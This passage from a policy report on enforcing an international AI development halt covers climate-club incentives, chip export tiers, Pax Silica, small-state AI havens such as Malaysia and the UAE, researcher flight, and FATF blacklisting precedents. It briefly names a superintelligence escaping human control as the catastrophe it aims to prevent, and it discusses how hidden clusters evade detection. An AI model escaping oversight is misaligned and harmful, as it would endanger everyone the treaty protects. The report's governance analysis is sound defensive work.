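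An AI agreement cannot easily copy this exception, because a poor state without obligations could host a data centre. Paying for the poor state's compliance would work better. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025) give some support for such payments in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*. According to Lashkaripour's summary, *What Is a Climate Club?*, they found that a global climate fund could sustain participation at a carbon price of about $119 a tonne, well above the $89 that the largest group of founders achieved without one. The two figures come from different models, so the fund may not account for the whole difference.

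Nordhaus's example depends on a majority of members being able to change how the money is divided whenever they like. A treaty could fix the formula in advance, for instance by paying each poor member the audited cost of its inspectors, and require near-unanimity to change it. Some haggling would remain, but the sums would be small compared with what the richest members stood to lose if the agreement failed.

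### When one outsider is enough

A more serious weakness of the climate comparison is that an AI agreement may fail to prevent a catastrophe if even one country stays out. If countries with 90 percent of the world's emissions join a climate club, their cuts still help, and a tonne saved in Germany does as much good as one saved in Brazil. Protection from catastrophic AI risk may instead be a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the least careful contributor. Smallpox eradication was a good of this kind. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, but if one country had let the disease keep circulating, every other country would have had to keep vaccinating. Similarly, if a single outsider can build a superintelligence that escapes human control, care taken everywhere else will not prevent the disaster.

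Nordhaus briefly considers a climate threshold beyond which damage becomes unlimited. He suspects that an agreement to stay below it could survive one country leaving, but not several coming and going. Even then, the danger depends on total emissions, so other countries could make up for one that left by emitting less. With AI, being more careful at home would not make up for another country's departure, and Nordhaus did not model a danger of that kind.

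Free-riding is much less appealing with weakest-link goods. If every other state complies and the last one knows that its own project could kill its citizens, it has a selfish reason to stop. A government may still refuse if it does not believe in the danger, trusts its own developers to avoid it, or expects another state to defect anyway. Tariffs and benefits can influence a sceptical government, but they do little to persuade one that expects others to cheat. For that government, good inspections matter more than money.

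The usual reply to the weakest-link objection is that a club can leave some states out as long as it keeps them below the capability at which they become dangerous. To see why this could work, suppose each outsider independently has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe each year.

| Outsiders | Chance for each, per year | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 87% |
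| 5 | 1% | 39% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 2% |

Recruiting nineteen of the twenty outsiders reduces the risk to 10 percent, while leaving all twenty outside but making each a hundred times less likely to succeed reduces it to 2 percent. On these numbers, a coalition should focus more on limiting what outsiders can do than on reducing their number.

The reply holds only if several things are true:

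- The states that make advanced chips, or already own large numbers of them, are members.
- Outsiders cannot obtain a nearly finished dangerous model by theft or download.
- The coalition can find a large project in time to stop it.
- The dangerous level stays out of reach as algorithms improve.

The last condition puts a time limit on the strategy. Suppose a dangerous training run would take 1,000 times the computation that the best-equipped outsider could perform in a year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold annually, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, that margin disappears in a little over six years. A margin of 100 lasts about four. If it falls 60-fold annually, the rate MIRI published later, the two margins last about twenty and thirteen months.

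Those rates come from a period when thousands of researchers worked on the problem and published much of what they learned. Progress would presumably slow under a research ban, though nobody knows by how much. The coalition could also extend the time by reducing outsiders' stock of chips. The reply is therefore plausible, for some years, for a small state that starts with almost no chips, but implausible for China or the United States. Bourany's best climate club would also be a poor model here. A climate club can do some good without the main fossil-fuel producers, but an AI coalition that left out a major chip producer would lose control of the chip supply, on which everything else depends.

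Iverson's lighter terms for a second tier could partly carry over to an AI agreement. Charging half the carbon price still cuts some emissions, whereas if a state enforced the training limit at only half its data centres, developers could train at the others. But a state with no large data centres could accept the same limit as everyone else with much less paperwork, perhaps by reporting chip imports and admitting inspectors on request.

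### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has already tried to sort countries into tiers of access to AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, let eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, buy American AI chips almost without restriction. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and export licenses for this tier faced a presumption of denial.

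Most countries fell in the middle. Each could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, with further allowances for companies that met American security standards. A government could double its national limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit.

This was close to a membership benefit in the economists' sense, because the United States could measure it, increase it for cooperative governments and withhold it from others. But the rule was an export control for keeping a lead, not a safety agreement. The United States asked governments in return to protect chips and model weights from its rivals, and it set no limit on what American companies could train. Even the small orders were large by the standard of MIRI's draft, because 1,700 H100s could exceed its training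 limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

It also shows how easily a government can take back such an offer. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because, it said, the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The formal repeal followed in November 2026. A government that had rewritten its export laws to earn a larger allowance would have received nothing. Promises of benefits, like threats, need to be credible, and a treaty that several states have ratified would be harder to abandon than a regulation that one department can withdraw.

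The complaint about status had some basis. The middle tier included Poland and Portugal, so the rule divided the European Union's single market. A coalition that ranked states by friendship instead of by what they did about AI would invite the same resentment.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American initiative on technology supply chains, relies more on attracting members than on limits. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. By the following summer it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the members in June and reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore belong to the wider initiative,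 although neither signed the later declaration on technology security.

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, offers members something like a club benefit. In the copy the Lithuanian government has posted online, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they promise to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technologies. The declaration does not limit AI development, require inspections or penalize members for leaving. Lithuania's copy omits a sentence about Trump's call for American leadership that appears in the copy printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

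The San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November 2026, goes further on security. VOA reports that it covers economic coercion, disruption of supplies, and the safety of ports, energy systems and computer networks, as well as theft and smuggling. Its ten signatories are the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

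Neither text is a safety agreement of the kind this report considers. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that its purpose was to win the AI race, make American systems the global default and secure the supply chains behind them. A coalition to halt AI development would want many of the same states to cooperate on chips, and officials who learn to trace smuggled chips together could use that skill for either effort. But states that joined to get more AI might leave if membership began to restrict it.

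Pax Silica is also a rather weak club. Nordhaus requires that members be able to exclude or penalise outsiders with little harm to themselves, and that no member wants to leave. Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Members have little reason to leave while they have few firm duties, but that is not evidence that they would stay if the duties became burdensome.

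### Coercion and exclusion

China has objected to groupings of this kind. According to VOA's paraphrase, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to a question about the San Francisco Declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity, and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming "closed, exclusive groupings". China has an interest in saying so, because American chip controls mainly target it. But poorer countries could make the same complaint about the MIRI draft's council, whose only two members would be the United States and China, the countries whose companies have done most to create the danger.

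Iverson expects critics to call his tiered climate club "neocolonial bullying". He replies that no climate agreement can work without some coercion, that the largest economies are best placed to apply it, and that second-tier countries gain the most, because they avoid much of the climate damage while paying a lower carbon price than the first tier. In the AI case, the argument depends more on a disputed premise, that superintelligence threatens everyone. If it does, a poor state gains its survival in return for forgoing an industry it does not have. But a government that thinks the danger is remote will see two rich countries forbidding others from developing AI as they have already done.

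The members of an agreement can answer the charge of exclusion by letting any state join on published terms. Open accession would distinguish their coalition from Pax Silica, whose choice of members critics find inconsistent, and from the Diffusion Rule, under which Washington assigned countries to tiers. It is less effective against the charge of coercion, because the exporter in the invented example can refuse only by paying $120 million a year in penalties. That charge would be weaker if states outside the founding pair had a say in the rules and if outsiders with equivalent rules were exempt from the penalties.

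Some proposals begin with a wider group. A 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advised Brazil's presidency of the G20, recommends that the G20 countries agree on norms for governing computing power "on just and equitable lines". It argues that a few actors now make decisions that affect everyone, for example through job losses and harmful uses of AI that spread across borders. The G20 includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so one reluctant member could hold up an agreement that those two powers wanted quickly.

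Sharing computing power would give poorer states a more tangible benefit than a seat at meetings. One percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, or about 200,000 chips, would cost about $6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. That is about 25 times the $240 million that the Montreal Protocol's parties offered for their fund's first three years, but rich members could afford it, and many of the chips already exist. If rich members kept the chips in their own data centres and gave poorer states free time on them, they would also avoid adding to the stock of chips that could be diverted.

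That arrangement would leave the recipients dependent. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* warns that whoever controls computing power also decides what people build with it. A poor state's health ministry might lose its chip time because of a quarrel over fishing rights. The coalition could reduce this risk by letting recipients vote on how to allocate the shared chips and by allowing suspension only for breaches of the AI rules.

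Using such benefits as an incentive also raises a moral problem. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that people around the world have a claim to benefit from new technologies because they contribute to them. It separately argues that justice requires states to divide the gains from the world economy fairly, because they enforce its rules with coercive sanctions and need to justify that power. If either argument is right, a coalition that withholds AI's benefits from a poor state may be withholding something it already owes that state.

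A coalition could respond by making some benefits unconditional. It might give every state the results of medical research done on the shared chips, but reserve chip time and money for members that accept inspection. The poor state in the invented example would then have slightly less reason to join. That seems acceptable, because non-members would receive only finished results, which nobody can turn into a dangerous model.

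## What a small jurisdiction needs to become an AI haven

The would-be host in the invented example earned $400 million a year by staying outside the agreement. Whether a real small state could earn nearly as much depends on what it can offer developers and how much of that the coalition can take away.

### Four roles

A jurisdiction can help foreign developers escape the rules in four ways, and few places are suited to all of them.

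| Role | What the jurisdiction must have | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting data centres | Advanced chips, reliable power, cooling and fast network links | Denying chips; penalties on the state's other trade |
| Hosting researchers | Visas, a tolerable place to live, and a government that refuses extradition | The duty on members not to assist banned research; denying rented chips; trade penalties |
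| Registering companies | A company register that hides owners | Ownership checks by chip sellers, cloud providers and banks in member states |
| Passing chips on | A busy port or free-trade zone, weak customs checks, and lawful access to chips | Export licences for that destination; chip tracking |

Hosting data centres is the most demanding role, because the host needs a lot of hardware that it cannot make. Registering companies requires little more than a law and an office. Registration doesn't provide a developer with chips, but it can hide who is buying or renting them. The American rule on rented chips therefore also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

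A seller can also bill a customer in one country and ship the goods to another. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent there. Most such arrangements are innocent, since large companies prefer to pay invoices from one office, but they make dishonest purchases harder to notice.

A company may need only rented data centre space to pass chips on. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The rented space would have made the chips appear to have a proper destination. Under the MIRI draft, a non-party would receive few chips that it could pass on, so the risk of re-export comes mostly from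 careless members and from states that stockpile chips before the agreement begins.

A single project can divide the roles among several places. Megaspeed, a cloud company, has its headquarters in Singapore and a unit called Speedmatrix in Malaysia. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports allegations that the Malaysian unit may have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed says it complies with American law. Whether or not the allegations are true, each government sees only part of a business structured this way.

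### What a cluster of each size can do

The table shows what a host or its customers would need for a training run. It uses the MIRI draft's figure of 700 watts per chip and the draft's assumptions about 2025 prices and training speed. The draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP. The larger figure, 5×10^26, is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Grok 4, a model from the American company xAI.

| H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP | How easily others could find it, according to the MIRI draft |
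|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 11 kW | 2 years | 1,000 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 70 kW | 117 days | 160 years | Quite difficult below about this size |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 MW | 28 hours | 580 days | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 70 MW | 3 hours | 58 days | Hard to hide |

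Servers, networking and buildings would add to the cost, and servers and cooling would roughly double the power needed. A buyer under embargo would also pay smugglers more than the 2025 price. Even if all this tripled the bill, a thousand chips would cost under $100 million, which many small states or their customers could raise.

Matching the frontier would be much harder. Ten thousand chips would take 19 months to reach the training compute estimated for Grok 4, a mid-2025 model since overtaken by newer ones. Doing the same run in three months would take about 64,000 chips, worth $2 billion. A small state can therefore afford to break a strict limit on training, but cannot afford to keep up with the leading companies while they are still advancing. If the agreement halted those companies, an outsider would have more time to catch up.

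Algorithmic progress lowers the number of chips needed in every row of the table. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in two years a thousand chips could produce roughly what ten thousand can now, a shift of nearly one row. At the disputed rate of sixtyfold a year, the same shift would take less than seven months. The coalition can lower its limits in response. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change them immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. But lower limits require members to monitor smaller clusters at home, and they don't affect the chips that outsiders already have.

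The draft's judgements about detection may also be too optimistic when applied to a state outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues list methods that would help foreign inspectors confirm what a state has declared. For a cluster of a thousand chips, they rate mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, surveillance of the black market and whistleblowers as very useful. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful at that size and do not count on electricity monitoring at all. A non-party state would file no reports and admit no inspectors, so members would have to rely on sellers and informants. The draft encourages but does not require members to help one another search such states.

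How easily a cluster can be hidden also depends on its surroundings. With cooling, a thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts. On an island of 15,000 people, the electricity company would notice that load, and most of the neighbours probably would too. In Malaysia, it would be about one part in 9,000 of the 12.3 gigawatts that analysts say has been secured for a pipeline of new data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). A cluster in a microstate would therefore be hard to keep secret from residents, but this helps the coalition only if one of them talks.

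### Income, trade and patrons

Small states import most of what they need, and almost none of them can make AI chips. Singapore's imports and exports total more than three times its annual output. This dependence makes small states look easy to pressure, but their budgets are also small enough that revenue from a few foreign customers is important.

Anguilla, a British territory of about 16,000 people in the Caribbean, already earns money from AI because its internet country code is .ai. In 2024 it made about $39 million from registering .ai addresses, nearly a quarter of its government's revenue. The business is harmless, but it shows that a modest amount of foreign money can make up a large share of a small government's revenue.

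Hosting a secret cluster would probably pay less. If a host charged developers an ordinary price, say a tenth of the value of their chips each year, a thousand H100s would bring in about $3 million and ten thousand would bring in $31 million, still less than Anguilla earns from internet addresses. To earn the $400 million in the invented example, the host would need about 128,000 chips, too many to hide from intelligence services.

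The exception is a developer who expects superintelligence to be worth almost any price. It would be paying for protection more than for floor space, and might offer a microstate $100 million a year to shelter a thousand chips. A fund for compliance costs is unlikely to match that, so the coalition would have to prevent the chips from arriving or make the government lose more in other ways than the developer pays it.

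The coalition could probably coerce an unprotected microstate. Import bans would achieve little, because a microstate exports few goods. But it typically depends on larger countries for fuel, food, tourists, flights and banking, and past campaigns against banking havens such as Nauru exploited this dependence. Some potential havens are also not fully sovereign. Britain conducts Anguilla's foreign relations, so if Britain joined the coalition, other members could complain to the British government.

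A powerful patron can help a small jurisdiction resist outside pressure. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored United Nations sanctions on North Korea, and the panel had to close. A patron can also buy exports that others boycott, or pay part of a government's budget. Supporting a small state in these ways may cost the patron very little.

A patron cannot supply AI chips it does not have. If the United States and China both enforced the embargo, few other states would have many to offer, and Russia would presumably keep its own. Patronage would then protect a haven better from trade penalties than from the chip embargo. If China stayed outside the agreement, it could offer both protection and chips.

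### Malaysia

The American campaign against chip diversion gives some idea of how host states behave under pressure. Malaysia, a mid-sized host, has had to respond most often.

Malaysia has a lot at stake. In early 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk that the country had been adding around three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that investors have put nearly $100 billion into the sector since 2021. By November 2026, 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that data centres also made up 35.2 percent of all investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of that year. Approved investment is not income, and some of these projects may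 never open, but any government would be reluctant to risk a third of its planned investment.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). A week earlier, reports had said that Washington was considering restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*, 2025). The government did not need a new law because it could use a catch-all clause that covers unlisted goods if someone knows or reasonably believes that they may help to spread weapons of mass destruction (Baker McKenzie, *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, 2025).

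The permits covered chips leaving the country or passing through it, so the government could not learn from them who was importing chips or renting them out. On 12 November 2026, Johari said that a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. He also said that day that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, and that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own data centres.

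Four days later, the United States released its rule on rented chips, which also required licences for shipments to Malaysia. By 18 November, Johari was telling operators to comply, and Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. The timing suggests that the American rule influenced him, although a growing public scandal over Megaspeed added to the pressure. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him telling reporters in Shenzhen, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip."

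Malaysia has promised to cooperate faster than it has learned what is happening in its data centres. On 1 December, more than sixteen months after the permits began, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The disclosure bill is not due in Parliament until 2027.

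Some of this ignorance comes from how the industry works. Many data centres are colocation sites, where the owner provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that these owners may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, and that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements. Electricity records would help only a little, because it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its power use alone, according to Tom's Hardware, as reported by The Vanguard USA.

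The planned law would also fall short of what an AI agreement needs. It would cover only chips under American export controls, so the operator of a data centre full of Chinese chips would not have to declare them. That makes sense for a government that mainly wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but a dangerous model could be trained on either kind of chip. The MIRI draft would require Malaysia, as a member, to register every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, whoever made the chips. It would also give inspectors the delivery records that Johari had to ask Washington for.

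Complying with the United States costs Malaysia less than these figures suggest. Many of its builders' clients are American companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which can file reports instead of getting the new licences. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank thought Malaysia might even gain business from American companies that struggle to build at home. Malaysia's compliance is therefore good evidence of how a host behaves when its best customers want it to follow the rules, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave if its customers had come to escape them.

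### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore has relied more on its criminal courts. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about who would receive computer servers. Ministers said the men had sent the servers on to Malaysia and that the servers might have contained Nvidia chips. The government also said it enforces export controls agreed by many countries but has no legal duty to enforce another country's own rules. Fraud charges let it act against the alleged deception without accepting such a duty.

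A non-party might give an AI coalition similar help if smugglers had lied to someone. If a company in the haven openly bought chips from a willing seller, nobody would have committed fraud, so prosecutors would need a local law that banned the purchase itself.

Singapore gained little trust by cooperating. The new American rule listed it as a high-risk destination the day after the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which Singapore had signed. The Commerce Department also blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba and several companies affiliated with Megaspeed. From Washington's point of view, the list is a reasonable precaution against what private companies do in a busy port. But governments have less reason to help a coalition that treats them much like governments that don't help.

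A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary may add more countries to the list after consulting other officials. This matters for places that pass chips on, since smugglers can move to a new port faster than a government can build a data centre. The MIRI draft restricts sales to every non-party from the start, so it doesn't need to add countries as smugglers move.

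The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Gulf state, has little need for hosting fees. Its sovereign wealth funds manage well over a trillion dollars, so it could easily pay for every cluster in the table. It also has plenty of energy but lacks chips, which has given the United States most of its influence over it. An American rule of October 2023 extended chip restrictions to the UAE and several of its neighbours, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). After that, each shipment needed its own licence, whether the buyer was Microsoft or G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

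The UAE negotiated relief from most of these restrictions. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to prevent diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A year later, the rule that tightened licensing for Malaysia and Singapore set a presumption of approval for most shipments to the UAE.

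Those 35,000 chips have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, enough to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about ten weeks. A rich state with a small population can therefore approach the frontier if the chip suppliers agree. Suppliers can attach conditions to each shipment, but once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, their main remaining threat is to refuse replacements. If the UAE later stayed outside an AI agreement, it would start with far more chips than any smuggler could easily assemble.

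All three governments made concessions because the United States could still sell them something they wanted. A coalition would have the same leverage only while it was recruiting members.

### Researchers who move abroad

Researchers are harder to stop at a border than chips. Article VIII of the MIRI draft is meant to address this by prohibiting assistance with banned research. This covers funding, hosting, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and helping people to collaborate. For example, a professor in a member state could not supervise a banned project in a haven.

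MIRI says these duties "travel with people and organizations", but the draft's wording does not quite achieve this. Article VIII requires each government to prevent banned research by anyone within its jurisdiction, and Article IX calls for governments to penalise "domestic researchers". Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It*, another version of the text, has the same limitation. A French researcher who has settled in a non-party state might fall outside French jurisdiction unless French law expressly covered what citizens do abroad.

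Some governments restrict by law what their nationals do abroad. American chip controls restrict how US persons anywhere in the world may support certain Chinese chip projects, even if no American goods are involved. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal law to banned activities by its own nationals, wherever they are. Scher and colleagues borrow from that convention in several other places and could borrow this clause too.

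A researcher could still take the haven's citizenship and renounce the old one, and the haven could refuse extradition. But a fugitive who risked arrest in every member state would have few places left to visit, perhaps for decades. That would deter many people from continuing their work, especially if they had families. It would be a much weaker deterrent to someone who believed that superintelligence was a few months away.

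The coalition could also pay researchers to stay. MIRI proposes funded positions in safer research, which would make former AI developers more expensive for a haven to hire. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Paying all of the top AI companies' technical staff, about 5,000 people, $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than the price of 100,000 H100s. The best-paid researchers earn far more than $500,000, so some would still be tempted to leave. The draft also includes interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures would burden thousands of people who don't plan to leave.

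How many people the coalition has to watch depends on which models it wants to prevent. David Luan, then head of an Amazon laboratory working on human-level AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power for a frontier model. If a haven attracted ten of them, members would have good reason to worry. But a developer who only wanted to exceed 10^24 FLOP could follow published methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them could presumably manage a training run of that size. Restricting researchers is therefore a weak substitute for restricting chips when enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

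A small group working on algorithms is probably the most dangerous thing a poor jurisdiction could realistically host. A hundred H100s cost about $3 million and can complete an experiment of 10^22 FLOP in little more than a day, so the group could run about 300 a year. Its data centre would fit in an ordinary building, and satellites would not identify it. If the group found a way to train models with much less computation, it could email the method anywhere.

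A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a ban on rented chips would keep the group from testing its ideas at a larger scale. The duty not to assist would slow the group further by cutting off money and collaborators in member states. To close the group down without force, members would need to persuade the host government to expel it. A government under pressure could do that within days, since it would lose little investment, but the researchers could reopen almost as quickly in another haven.

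## What pressure on financial, tax and shipping havens achieved

Banks, companies and shipowners have moved from one haven to another for decades, and larger states have tried to stop them. Campaigns against money laundering, tax evasion and unsafe ships all had to change how small jurisdictions that profited from lax rules behaved. No AI haven of the kind MIRI fears exists yet, so these campaigns are the best evidence of how such a haven might respond to pressure.

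### How banks enforce a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime) and the financing of terrorism. It has about forty members, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Roughly every ten years, experts review each country's laws and how well they work. The FATF publishes a grey list of countries that fall short but have promised to fix the problems, and a blacklist of the worst cases. After the FATF's meeting in October 2026, the blacklist contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Trager and colleagues partly modelled their scheme for certifying states on this system.

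The lists matter mainly because banks use them. The political scientist Julia Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that national laws require banks to make know-your-customer checks and to look harder at risky customers, but leave banks to decide which customers are risky. Regulators imposed fines of close to $2 billion in 2021 for failures of this kind, and the FATF's lists give banks a simple way to decide. Customers in a listed country may then wait longer for payments, pay more for them, or lose their accounts. National Law Review points out that grey-listing a country does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected with it, so some of this burden comes from banks doing more than the rules require.

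Small countries are particularly exposed because their banks usually need an account with a large international bank to make payments in dollars, and the large bank earns little from it. If the large bank also risks a fine, closing the account is often cheapest. Morse said that Caribbean banks that once dealt with four or five international banks now have only one in each country, partly because of the cost of these checks. For a while, no bank would serve Nauru or Vanuatu.

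Local bankers then have a reason to ask for stricter regulation, which bankers rarely do. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform, because the country's listing had raised their costs.

### Nauru

Nauru is a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people. It turned to laundering money for Russian crime syndicates in the mid-1990s, when its phosphate exports ran out, according to Global Finance's *Money Launderers Find Fewer Places to Hide*. For a fee, it licensed some 400 shell banks, which had no offices or staff on the island.

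| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The FATF lists Nauru as uncooperative, and the US Treasury warns American banks about it |
| December 2001 | The FATF asks its members to take countermeasures |
| January 2002 | The US Treasury issues a second warning |
| 2003 | The US Treasury proposes to cut Nauru off from the American financial system |
| October 2004 | FATF members withdraw the countermeasures |
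| October 2005 | The FATF removes Nauru from its list |
| 2008 | The US Treasury withdraws its warnings |

Nauru abolished all 400 of its banks, and the FATF then removed the country from its original list, leaving only Nigeria and Myanmar. FinCEN (2008), the Treasury bureau that issued the American warnings, explained this sequence when it withdrew them.

The campaign against Nauru's shell banks worked largely because a shell bank is useless unless other banks will deal with it. The United States and its allies could therefore make Nauru's bank licences worthless from abroad. Nauru also gave up little by closing the banks, which employed almost nobody on the island.

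But the FATF's list was only one of several pressures on Nauru. The United States also threatened to cut it off from the dollar, a threat few listed countries face. Nauru depended on foreign aid too, and according to RNZ's *Nauru taken off money laundering blacklist* (2005), the delisting was expected to relax restrictions on how it could use donors' money. And in 2001 Australia began paying Nauru to house asylum seekers, which gave the government another source of income just as it came under pressure to close the banks. The case suggests that a microstate will abandon a business that depends on foreign banks if the country with the largest economy insists and other money is available, but it doesn't show that a list alone would be enough.

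The pressure also took almost four years to work, counting from the call for countermeasures to the delisting. The process is still slow, even for a rich microstate that cooperates. The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the FATF had found that Monaco had substantially completed its reforms. Monaco left the list on 30 October, after 28 months.

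### What listing does to laws and money

The effect on laws is easiest to see. In 2009 about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism, and six years later more than 100 did. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes much of this change to listing. In her talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she said that almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law within 60 months, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries.

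Listed countries started with weaker laws, so they had more room to improve, and they needed the new laws to get off the list. But those facts don't explain why unlisted countries with similar gaps, including Germany and Brazil, took longer to fill them.

Economists disagree about how much money listed countries lose. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and finds that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, mainly loans and trade credit, each fell by roughly 3 percent of GDP. The study used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for, such as interest rates and economic growth.

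Lagarda and Verastegui's Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026) found a smaller effect. It separated the effect of the announcement from the changes investors make beforehand, when a listing already looks likely. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country with annual output of $20 billion, that would be $65 million to $130 million a quarter, compared with $380 million by Kida and Paetzold's estimate.

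Some evidence suggests that FATF listing had no effect on lending by foreign banks. Morse estimated that listing reduced this lending by about 15 percent, but only ten of the listed countries had complete enough data for her model. A later analysis of all 47 countries listed during the period and 88 others found a fall of between 2 and 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that banks consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so the FATF's judgement of a whole country may add little.

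Listing can change laws even if the financial harm is small, because governments act on what they expect to happen. Jason Sharman, a political scientist who studies havens, quotes an official who compared the threat of blacklisting to "a gun to the head". An AI coalition might benefit from similar fears, at least until a government defied it and suffered no great loss. The statistics are also a poor guide to microstates, which seldom publish the quarterly figures that these studies need.

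Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of their lost inflows after delisting, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This weakens the incentive to reform, since a government cannot count on getting its business back. Cloud providers might be similarly slow to resume serving a country after a coalition had told them it was dangerous. To encourage reform, the coalition would then need to promise more than delisting, such as a guaranteed allocation of rented chips.

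### Good laws and weak practice

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with the FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records showed that bankers at HSBC's Swiss subsidiary had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, leaked from a law firm, showed that banks and lawyers around the world had routinely broken anti-laundering rules.

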